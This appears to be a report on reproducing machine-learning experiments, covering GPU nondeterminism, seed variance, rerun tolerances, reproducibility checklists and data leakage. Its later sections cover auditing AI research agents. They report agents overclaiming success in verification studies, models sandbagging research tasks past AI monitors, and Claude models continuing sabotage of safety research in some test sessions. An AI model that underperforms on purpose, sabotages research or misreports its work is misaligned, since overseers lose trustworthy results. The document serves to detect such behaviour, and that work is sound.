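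Two runs can produce different numerical results even with the same data in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which comes to zero in single precision, although subtracting first gives the correct 10⁻⁶. A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and some training operations add the partial sums in whatever order the units finish. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

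Changing the hardware adds further differences. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c and others round twice. Different makers' chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed, so two runs with "seed 7" may share none of their random choices.

Software libraries can also make reruns differ. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a rerun on the same machine matched the original exactly at only 30% of positions in the text. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't fix this. The cause was the attention routine in one version of the cuDNN library, and switching it off made reruns identical without slowing them down. A reviewer should therefore test whether a job repeats exactly rather than rely on a setting named "deterministic".

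Rerunning an evaluation can also change a model's answers, because a server usually processes several requests together and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the same prompt about Richard Feynman, with random sampling turned off. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

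That difference is harmless, but in a long chain of reasoning one changed word can lead to a different answer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which changing the batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine points, compared with the filter study's gain of two points.

### Bitwise and statistical agreement

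Two results agree bitwise if every bit is the same. They agree statistically if they differ by no more than chance would explain.

Bitwise agreement is strong evidence that the record of a run is accurate. If a reviewer repeats run 23 and gets a checkpoint with the same hash, the declared code, data and settings almost certainly produced the original. If the hashes don't match, the reviewer can look for the first operation where the runs differ. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, uses this method to find faults in large training runs, where loss curves are too noisy to reveal the cause.

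But a rerun with the same seed can't show whether the 63.0% was luck, because it would repeat any luck in the original run. To find out, the reviewer has to change the seed, and then the results can only be expected to agree statistically.

Repeating a run exactly is much easier on one machine than on different hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that models gave bitwise identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of the model among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. A reviewer inside the company can usually meet these conditions, but an outside reviewer with different GPUs often can't.

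### What exact repetition costs

The usual way to stop other requests from affecting an answer is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. It instead pads every batch to the same size while the model generates its answers, which preserves most of the faster routines. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, checks it, and goes back if it finds a mismatch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), LLM-42's overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need exact repetition. That suits a company that needs exact repetition only for evaluations.

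| Source | What repeats exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Answers, whatever else the server is processing | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, on fixed hardware and software | 32.6 milliseconds per generation step instead of 19.4, against 88.4 with the usual method |
| Qiang and colleagues | The attention part of the backward pass in training | Up to 37.9% lower throughput in that part before their improvements, which made it up to 1.28 times as fast |
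| Donaghy and colleagues | A whole training run, on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | About 5 times slower on 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times slower on eight |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading Chinese developer's training and inference software as deterministic throughout, with minimal overhead. So exact repetition on fixed hardware is now practical for large models. Exact repetition on any hardware still takes much more compute. A fivefold increase would raise the filter study from 320 GPU-hours to 1,600, which is hard to justify when the company could keep some GPUs of the original type for audits.

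### How much scores vary between seeds

Two older papers persuaded many researchers to take this variation seriously. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016), and a careless researcher could have presented the two groups as different algorithms.

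Bouthillier and colleagues compared several sources of variation on five tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). The choice of examples for the test set generally caused more variation than the initial weights or the data order. The ideal way to measure all the variation is to search for new settings before every run, but this takes a lot of computing. They found that searching once and then varying as many other random choices as possible came close, with 51 times less computing.

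How much a language model's results vary between seeds depends heavily on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to study the effect of artificial training data on models with 3 billion parameters. Large gains on two tests appeared with every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examined fine-tuning with five seeds and found that the variance in accuracy was only 0.07 on one task and far larger on others. A team therefore can't apply another paper's standard deviation to its own experiment. The filter study's 0.8 points, for example, applies only to that study's model and test.

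Two papers differ on whether the seed or the choice of test questions affects scores more, but they varied the seed at different stages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained its model with a new seed, which moved scores about twice as much as the sampling error from a test of 1,000 questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) only repeated the evaluation of a finished model. It found standard deviations below 0.5 points across seeds and calls the choice of test items the dominant source of uncertainty. A reviewer of the filter study needs new training seeds to see how much the models vary, and new questions to see how much the result depends on the test.

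Repeating the evaluation sometimes changes the score substantially. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on reasoning tests. The smallest test had 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raised the score by more than three points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the reviewer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs on each side is approximately

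n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With σ = 0.8 and δ = 1 point, n is about 10, so the comparison takes 20 runs and 160 GPU-hours. (This treats σ as known. If the reviewer has to estimate it from the same runs, one or two more per side are needed.)

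Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs required. Detecting a two-point gain takes about three runs per side, but detecting a half-point gain takes about 40 per side, or 640 GPU-hours in all. With 20 runs per side, the filter study could reliably detect a gain of about 0.7 points. If an agent reports a gain of 0.3 points from three runs per side, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from rerunning the experiment at the same size.

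### Setting the tolerance before the rerun

For a rerun with the same seed, the tolerance should cover only numerical differences. It can be zero on the same hardware with deterministic software. Otherwise, the reviewer can set it by repeating one run several times and measuring how much the results vary, much as Nguyen and colleagues do for short segments of training.

With new seeds, the reviewer has to allow for luck in both the original and the rerun. If the original had n runs per side and the rerun has m, the two gains should differ by no more than this in 95% of honest cases:

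tolerance = 1.96 × σ × √(2/n + 2/m)

Suppose the 61.0% and 63.0% in the filter study are each the average of 20 runs. The last column of this table gives the chance that the rerun would still pass if the filter did nothing and the agent had invented the gain.

| New runs per side | GPU-hours | Gains that count as agreement | Chance that a useless filter passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −0.3 to 4.3 points | 59% |
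| 3 | 48 | 0.6 to 3.4 points | 17% |
| 10 | 160 | 1.1 to 2.9 points | 0.07% |

One new pair of runs is too few, since it could show no gain and still be consistent with the report. Small reruns are dangerous because more noise widens the tolerance, which makes the rerun easier to pass. A reviewer should therefore work out both columns, the range and the chance of a false pass, before starting the rerun. Three runs per side might be enough for a routine check, and ten for a filter that will go into the next large model.

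The reviewer should record the tolerance before seeing any new scores, because it is tempting to widen it afterwards. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents reproduce papers, fixed the target result, the tolerance and the computing budget for each paper before any agent started.

### What a successful rerun cannot show

A rerun repeats the original's mistakes. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Google retrained an open model from the Allen Institute for AI on different chips and with different software. At one point their version seemed to be beating the original, but a bug in the data loader had caused it to memorise training text. Running the same code again would have produced the same misleadingly good loss curve. The engineers found the bug by testing the model on text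 it hadn't trained on.

The table shows which faults in the filter study each kind of repetition would expose.

| Fault | Same code, same seed | Same code, new seeds | New code, new test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the score | Yes | Yes, with enough runs | Probably |
| The agent reported its luckiest seed | No | Yes, with enough runs | Yes, with enough runs |
| The agent tuned the threshold on the test questions | No | No | Probably |
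| The unfiltered runs had a poor learning rate | No | No | Only if the new team tunes both sides |
| The declared settings include an unapproved change | No | No | No, unless someone checks the approval |

The last row applies even to very large reruns. The Google team used a simpler learning-rate schedule than the original and a slightly different release of the data, yet its loss curve still matched the published one. That is reassuring about the model, but it also means a reviewer could not have detected either change from the loss curve alone.

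### When a replication is worth its price

A replication takes more work than a rerun because somebody has to write new code and perhaps collect new test questions. It is worth doing when a lot of compute depends on the decision and the most likely faults are ones that a rerun would repeat. Suppose the next model will take 1 million GPU-hours, and a filter that doesn't work would waste 2% of them, or 20,000 GPU-hours. If the reviewer estimates a 5% chance that a replication would expose a bad filter, the replication would save 1,000 GPU-hours on average, while ten new runs per side would take 160. The same replication would not be worth doing for a filter that will only go into a small internal tool.

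A failed replication is hard to interpret because the new team may have misunderstood the method. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long effort, published in 2019, that replicated 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. Some of the other 93 papers may still have been correct. Rerunning the original code first therefore makes sense. If it reproduces the result and the new code doesn't, the reviewer can look for the difference between them.

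### Runs that nobody can afford to repeat

Google's repetition of Olmo 3 covered about 5.9 trillion tokens, and few organisations would do that just to check a result. Three other options take less compute, and each checks something different.

The reviewer can repeat the experiment on a smaller model. With a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, each run needs about a hundredth of the compute, so all 40 runs of the filter study would take roughly 3 GPU-hours. However, the effect may depend on model size, since a small model might benefit from losing low-quality text that a larger one could learn from. Trying two or three sizes would show whether the gain shrinks as the model grows, although the reviewer would still have to extrapolate to the original size.

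Another option is to repeat only part of the run. Amirkhanyan and colleagues also trained a version from their own random weights for about 50,000 steps, 3.5% of the full length, and its loss closely followed the original's. This suggests that their main result didn't depend on starting from the original weights. A partial run like this can't rule out a change later in training. To check for one, the reviewer would have to rerun a sample of later segments from saved checkpoints.

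The rerun that takes the least compute is evaluating the saved checkpoints again. This would expose a misreported score, and with new questions it could also expose leakage. If the filter's gain fell from 2.0 points to 0.3 on new questions of the same kind, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect that the agent had tuned the filter to the old ones. The reviewer should keep the batch size and hardware the same, or allow for their effect on the scores. Evaluation alone can't establish how the checkpoints were trained.

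### How well AI agents reproduce papers

Agents could do much of this work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the maintainers of CORE-Bench, a benchmark that supplies a paper's code and data, declared it solved after a late-2025 model scored 78% on its hardest tasks. But the paper also reports that no agent tested on PRBench reproduced a physics paper from start to finish.

RECLAIM is harder than CORE-Bench because it includes papers whose authors released only some of the material. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them for the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. An AI auditor traced every reported number to the job that produced it.

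| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

These figures probably understate what agents can do now, because the test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. In 63 of 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Lack of compute was rarely the problem, since the average failed attempt used 29% of its budget. Among the experiments that needed the most compute, only one attempt in 48 succeeded, and the agents used 6% of the available GPU-hours.

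In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the seeds and hardware had caused the difference, because nobody had reproduced the papers on the same machines. A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by first measuring how much results vary between seeds, as in the filter study.

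An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose 10% of papers are wrong, and an agent never reproduces a wrong one but succeeds with 41% of papers overall. It fails on the other 59%, so only about one failure in six (10/59) involves a wrong paper. If it succeeded with 80% overall, half of its failures (10/20) would involve wrong papers. The filter study should be much easier to reproduce than a stranger's paper because its code, data, seeds and hardware are all available, so a failure there would deserve more attention.

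The agents' own verdicts are even less useful. The agents claimed success in 128 attempts, but the auditor confirmed only 73 successes in total. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. A reviewer who delegates a rerun should therefore compare the new scores in the output files with the tolerance and ignore the agent's verdict.

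## Have reproducibility standards worked in machine learning?

Reproducibility standards probably led more machine learning researchers to publish their code, although the share who do so has recently fallen. There is much less evidence that they made published results more reliable. The standards also depend on authors to describe their work honestly, which is a bigger weakness when the author is an AI agent that can fill out any form in seconds.

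### Checklists, code policies and badges

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the reproducibility programme that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The organisers expected, but did not require, researchers to release their code if their accepted paper presented experiments with a new algorithm. All authors had to complete a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they had described how they ran the experiments and clearly defined their error bars. Volunteers, many of them students doing a course project, signed up to reproduce 173 of the accepted papers.

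Other organisations award badges. The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs many computer science conferences, has badges for papers whose files are available or whose results someone has reproduced or replicated. An availability badge shows only that the files exist. Nobody seems to have measured whether badges improve research, and Pineau and colleagues list the effect of badges on volunteers as an open question.

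*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a longer checklist for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and the social sciences. Nineteen researchers agreed on its 32 questions, which come with written guidance. Authors can use the checklist to design a study, and referees and journals can use it to judge one. It isn't strict, however, since the researchers suggest in the template published by Princeton University that authors and referees decide which items are relevant.

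### Code release rose, then fell

The share of NeurIPS papers with code by the time of the final version rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, under the new policy. The policy may not explain the whole increase, because Pineau and colleagues had no comparison group and code sharing was already becoming more common. ICML, another leading conference, reached 67% in 2019 with a different policy.

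The rise didn't last. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined papers accepted by five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and at two of them it had been falling since 2023. Over the same period, a growing share of papers were on topics that call for experiments, so the drop isn't due to an influx of pure theory. Papers with code also received more than twice as many citations on average as those without. Hicsonmez and colleagues hope this will encourage researchers to release code, but acknowledge that it is only a correlation. Well-known laboratories might be more likely both to release code and to attract citations.

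Reviewers made limited use of the code authors supplied. In the NeurIPS survey, reviewers reported 5,298 cases where code was available. They looked at it in 2,255 (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their initial submission, but for more than a quarter of those papers, no reviewer confirmed this. Some of those reviewers may not have noticed the link.

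The checklist answers are also hard to take at face value. Researchers said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, yet they said error bars did not apply in 36%, even though only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to do better in review, but careful researchers probably write better papers and can also answer "yes" to more questions. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the work.

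### What predicts a successful reproduction

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes one researcher's long effort to replicate 255 papers without their authors' code. Raff counted a paper as replicated if newly written code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 63.5% of the papers met that standard. Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper to see which were associated with successful replication.

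Papers with public code were not significantly easier to rebuild from their text alone (p = 0.213). Raff deliberately avoided using released code and excluded any paper whose code Raff had seen before succeeding, so this result does not measure whether releasing code helps.

Readable papers and papers that specified their settings were more likely to replicate. The readability result is partly circular, since Raff scored readability by how many readings it took to implement the method, and a faulty method might take more readings. According to Pineau and colleagues, Raff replicated 85% of papers when the authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. But authors who know that their results are sound may be more willing to answer.

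Other studies give very different rates because they measured different things. Raff cites a study by Gundersen and Kjensmo that put reproducibility at 26%, but they defined it by what a paper documented and did not test whether that documentation was enough to reproduce the result. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) describes an attempt by Collberg and Proebsting to run the code from 601 papers on computer systems. They succeeded 32.3% of the time when time was short and they couldn't contact the authors, 48.3% with ample time, and 54.0% with ample time and the author's help. Help from the author added only about six points here, which makes it more likely that much of the gap in Raff's study came from which authors chose to reply. (Running existing code is a different task from writing it again, so the comparison is rough.)

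All of these studies examined papers from before the NeurIPS programme, so they can't show whether it helped. To find out, someone would have to try to reproduce similar papers from before and after the programme began, or from conferences with and without such a programme.

### Leakage that peer review missed

Data leakage is the best-documented cause of errors in published machine learning results. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews and critiques from 17 fields, which together identified errors in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

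Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors, so these totals don't show how common errors are. One review on their list, in law, found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and another, in neuroimaging, found them in 18 of 122. The totals are probably too low, since most reviewers read only a paper's text, not its code. Errors can also go unnoticed in prominent papers. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

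Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The filter study could suffer from any of them:

| Type of leakage | How it could happen in the filter study |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | The agent scores the models on text they trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | The agent sets the filter's quality scale using a pool of text that includes the test questions |
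| Selecting features on both sets | The agent decides which signs of quality to use by trying them on the test questions |
| Duplicates across the two sets | The training text contains copies of test questions |
| Illegitimate inputs | Each question carries a file name that gives away the answer |
| Test data from before the training data | The agent claims that the model can forecast events, but it trained on text written after them |
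| Training and test data that depend on each other | The test questions come from the same web pages as the training text |
| A biased test sample | The agent drops the hardest questions |

The first four are failures to keep the test set separate. The last three occur when the test doesn't match the claim, so a reviewer has to know the claim before looking for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined the prediction of civil wars in detail. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on the subject and narrowed them to 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models were better. All four appeared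 in top-ten journals.

One paper filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which could leak information from one set to the other. Two more papers reused a dataset with this fault. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for civil war itself. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers. In the other, the difference in scores fell from 0.14 to 0.01, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

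A referee couldn't have found these errors by reading the papers. An author can truthfully write "we filled in missing values and tested the model on separate data" whether they split the data before or after filling in the values, and only the code shows the order. Because the data were public too, Kapoor and Narayanan could fix the mistake and measure how much of the result depended on it. Referees often don't receive code, and those who do rarely have time to do the same.

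Publishing code therefore made it possible to find the errors but didn't prevent them, and they went unnoticed until someone took the time to look. Careful authors who publish their code also face more criticism than authors who keep theirs private. No one can tell how many papers without public code have the same fault.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose an "info sheet" of 21 questions, in which authors argue that their work is free of each type of leakage. They report that the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four papers. However, they already knew those papers' faults, and finding unknown faults is much harder. They also warn that a false answer could reassure a referee, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

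### What AI research systems disclose

Ding and colleagues found that 83% of systems had released code and 38% had released seeds or traces, but their sample was small, with only 24 systems. They searched for papers up to June 2026, found 125 after removing duplicates, judged 35 to be relevant, and coded 26 in full. They excluded two of those because they did not describe working systems.

The 38% is generous because a system needed only seeds or traces to be counted. The survey's appendix lists seeds for three systems and traces for eight, and only two systems have both. The 83% is also generous because Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs. With so few systems, each one moves the percentages by about four points.

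One person labeled the systems from full papers, and a second relabeled ten of them from abstracts alone. The two agreed on 90% of labels for released files, 60% for how the developers checked novelty and whether they disclosed how they selected results, and 50% for how autonomous a system was. The high agreement on released files is odd because abstracts rarely mention them, according to the survey. Ding and colleagues accept that this check doesn't validate the full readings. The gap in release rates between code and seeds or traces is large enough that a few labeling errors wouldn't erase it, but the other percentages are only a rough guide.

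They turn their findings into a checklist of eight disclosures, each with the minimum evidence that should count:

| Disclosure | Minimum evidence | Systems that provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | A list of those points | 88% |
| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Attempts and selection | The number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Seeds or traces | Material from which someone can repeat the run | 38% |
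| Novelty check | The method, with a sample checked independently | 38% |
| Baseline | Its source and how much tuning it received | Not measured |
| Independent reviewer | An evaluator other than the system that made the claim | Not measured |
| Preregistered hypotheses | A timestamped record | Not measured |

*The percentages show who disclosed something of each kind, not who met the full standard of evidence.*

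The checklist is better than most because it requires more than a repository link or an agent's own assurance. Its main omission is the total compute used. Ding and colleagues argue elsewhere in the survey that a gain means little without a disclosed compute budget.

### Publication rules for AI-run research

Conferences and journals have no settled standard for AI-run research. Ding and colleagues cite interviews with researchers who built systems on language models and disagreed about how much to report of their prompts, settings and model names. The researchers' reviewers were also inconsistently sceptical.

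Hicsonmez and colleagues report that arXiv, where many researchers post papers before peer review, now requires first-time posters to get an endorsement, partly because of dishonest AI-generated papers. The rule screens people without checking their experiments. In 2026, CVPR, a computer vision conference, let authors upload experiment logs, but this was optional and mainly meant to track computing use.

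Hicsonmez and colleagues propose going further by having reviewers check the evidence. Authors would submit their logs, model output files, and scoring code. A reviewer would then compare the logs with the paper and recalculate the score. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, recalculating the score took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one.

That is modest for one paper but not for a whole conference. Liu and Sharma put this year's submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, at 60,000. Spending an hour on each would take 60,000 hours, so a conference would probably have to check only the papers it intended to accept. Authors could also cheat under the proposal by forging the output files.

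### Which requirements still work for agents

These standards suit researchers who have a reputation to protect and limited time. A researcher who gives a false answer on a reproducibility checklist risks embarrassment if a colleague tries the code. Preparing code for release also takes effort, so a well-documented repository is some evidence of care. An AI agent has no career to lose, and it can document a broken experiment as neatly as a sound one.

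Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a research agent, controlled only by its prompt, claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only after the researcher built checks into the system. An agent's own confirmation that it followed a standard is therefore very weak evidence that it did.

It also helps that agents can supply files with little effort. Hicsonmez and colleagues list lack of time and the departure of the original developer among the common reasons for withholding code. Neither reason excuses an agent, so a company can require complete files for every experiment, though it should give the agent less credit for supplying them.

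| Requirement | What an agent could supply without sound work | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Release the code | A tidy repository that doesn't produce the reported score | Run it on a clean machine |
| Report the metric | A number it typed in | Recalculate the score from answers saved by the evaluation service |
| Provide seeds and traces | A plausible log written afterwards | Compare them with the scheduler's records |
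| State the number of attempts | Any number | Count the jobs |
| Use a fair baseline | A paragraph about equal tuning | Count the tuning runs on each side |
| Rule out leakage | A fluent argument for each of the eight types | Read the data-handling code, search for overlap, and test on new questions |
| Say where people intervened | A list of approvals | Ask the people named |

Checklist answers, like an agent's stated reasons for its decisions, are useful only if a reviewer can test them. A company could require each answer to make a claim specific enough to disprove, such as "We chose the threshold of 0.5 using validation data only", and to name the file that supports it.

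Reviewers have to judge whether the test questions represent what the company wants the model to do and whether an input is legitimate, because there is no such file to check. The agent's argument may be a useful starting point, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it is right.

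## How can a reviewer tell deliberate underperformance from honest failure?

A reviewer usually can't tell from a single experiment, because an agent that tried and failed can leave the same code, logs and scores as one that underperformed on purpose. Other evidence, such as the agent's results on comparable tasks or its response to a little extra training, can show that it was capable of more, but rarely shows why it did less.

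### Four explanations for the same result

Suppose the agent in the filter study had instead reported that the filter doesn't help, after its 20 filtered runs averaged 61.1% and its 20 unfiltered runs averaged 61.0%. The registry is complete, the hashes match, and the scheduler's records account for all 320 GPU-hours. Yet a good researcher testing the same filter would have found a gain of two points.

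The agent may have lacked the skill to get that gain, made little effort (for example, by keeping the first settings that ran without crashing), or had bad luck with its random seeds. It may also have been sandbagging, meaning that it intended to find nothing. A clean record fits all four explanations because it shows only what the agent did.

When several explanations predict the same data, more data of the same kind can't separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Here the 40 runs are enough to rule out luck, since the 95% range for the gain is −0.4 to 0.6 points, well short of two points. But repeating the same code a hundred times would not separate the other three explanations.

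Comparing the run with the approved specification may not expose deliberate underperformance either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. An agent that deliberately underperforms is following an unsanctioned strategy, but it may use only authorised actions to do so.

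Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) reported experiments in which models lowered their performance on research tasks and AI monitors did not always notice. Anthropic thought, though, that people would have noticed the cases it saw.

### Why negative results need extra checks

A false claim that a filter improves a model tends to be discovered, because someone uses the filter in a larger model and the gain doesn't appear. If an experiment wrongly finds that the filter doesn't help, a company will drop it and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Later agents will skip the idea too if they consult the experiment registry before choosing what to try.

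An honest experiment can miss a real effect because it has too few runs. With one filtered and one unfiltered run, a true gain of two points would fail to reach statistical significance about 58% of the time. A reviewer should therefore ask how large a gain the experiment could have missed. If three runs of each kind show no gain, the true gain could still be as high as 1.3 points. With 20 runs of each kind, that limit falls to 0.5 points.

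Underperformance is more dangerous when the experiment is a safety test. Developers test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide on safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model that underperforms on these tests could reach users with too few safeguards.

Laboratory scientists guard against false negatives with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the experiment works. A reviewer could similarly include a second filter that reliably raises accuracy by two points, without telling the agent which filter is which. Three runs with it would take 24 GPU-hours. If the agent finds no gain from that filter either, its negative result on the new filter is very weak evidence that the new filter doesn't work.

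### Four out of ten

Reference tasks apply the same idea to the agent as a whole. They are tasks of known difficulty that the company mixes in with the agent's ordinary work. Suppose an agent normally solves 80% of comparable tasks but solves only 4 of 10 reference tasks. If it was trying as hard as usual, and success on one task doesn't affect the others, the chance of a result that bad is

P(4 or fewer) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k), for k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.6%

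An agent making an honest effort would score this low only 0.6% of the time, which is rare enough to justify an inquiry. But the reviewer wants to know how likely it is that the agent made an honest effort, given its low score. That also depends on how common sandbagging and honest effort were to begin with, so the 0.6% figure doesn't imply a 99.4% chance that the agent was sandbagging.

Suppose that in 100,000 such checks, 100 agents underperform deliberately and another 2,000 have an innocent problem, such as a broken library or unexpectedly hard tasks. Suppose also that half of each group solves four tasks or fewer.

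| Situation | Checks | Checks with 4 or fewer solved | Share of all low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | 100 | 50 | 3% |
| Innocent problem with the tools or tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Nothing unusual | 97,900 | 624 | 37% |

With these invented figures, a low score raises the chance of sandbagging from 0.1% to 3%. If one agent in 100 sandbagged, the same score would raise the chance to about 24%. If 30,000 honest agents each took the check once, about 190 would score this low by chance and be false alarms.

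This calculation depends heavily on the tasks being comparable. If the agent normally solves tasks like these ten 60% of the time, it would solve four or fewer of them about 17% of the time. The tasks may also share a software environment, in which case one fault could spoil several of them.

The reviewer should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They can inspect the tools, look at how other agents did on the same ten tasks, and then give the agent 20 more. At its usual rate, the agent would solve 11 or fewer of the 20 only 1% of the time. If its rate had fallen to 40%, that would happen 94% of the time. A second low score would therefore make luck a very unlikely explanation, but the reviewer would still have to separate inability, low effort and intent.

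Reference tasks are much worse at detecting small drops. If an agent's success rate fell from 80% to 70%, the reviewer would need about 110 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

### How often models undermine research

The share of agents that sandbag is the least certain number in the table. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), an AISI study of four Claude models working as research agents inside an AI company. The team gave the models opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no case in which one did so unprompted. All four sometimes completed only part of a task, which is hard to interpret.

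The team also placed the models in sessions where earlier actions had begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its output didn't match its reasoning, so a reviewer would have needed to read both. Opus 4.7 Preview's zero is the hardest figure to trust, because that model was notably more likely to suspect it was being tested.

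In *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to the model pursuing its goal or playing its role too enthusiastically, which is almost the opposite of holding back. The rate tended to fall close to zero when the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave.

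Both studies suggest that deliberate sabotage is rare in current models, so a reviewer should start from that assumption. But neither measures how often agents sandbag in ordinary work, and rare behaviour is hard to rule out by testing. Even 300 runs with no cases would be consistent with a true rate of 1%.

### Repeating the work with someone else

The most direct way to check a suspicious negative result is to give the same question to another agent or a person, without showing them the original report. A second agent should come from a different model family, because a copy of the first may share its weaknesses and any reason it had for holding back. If the second agent finds a two-point gain, the reviewer knows the original conclusion was wrong and can compare the two sets of settings. Even if a poor learning rate accounts for the whole discrepancy, the reviewer may still not know why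 the first agent chose it.

If the second agent also fails, the reviewer learns much less, especially if that agent is a weaker model. Anthropic found that when a weaker model revised deliberately poor work, it didn't restore the stronger model's usual performance and often made the result worse. Those models are now several generations old, but the problem remains whenever the suspected agent is the best one available. A human expert may then be the better choice, but the check would take days of work, so it makes sense only for important results.

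The reviewer can also compare the agent's transcripts from similar tasks. Anthropic points out that this could expose a model that deliberately underperforms on only some of them. If the agent tunes its settings carefully in nine experiments and not at all in the tenth, the reviewer should ask what was different about the tenth.

### Comparing an earlier checkpoint

If an earlier checkpoint of the same model solves tasks that the current one fails, the model once had the ability. That makes inability a less likely explanation for the failure, though further training can make a model forget skills.

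Small comparisons of this kind provide weak evidence. Suppose the earlier checkpoint solves 8 of 10 tasks and the current one solves 4. If the two were equally good and solved 12 tasks between them, the earlier one would still solve 8 or more about 8% of the time by chance. A score of 4 out of 10 is much stronger evidence of a decline when compared with a well-measured rate of 80%. A reviewer should therefore run the earlier checkpoint on far more than ten tasks, or use its existing record.

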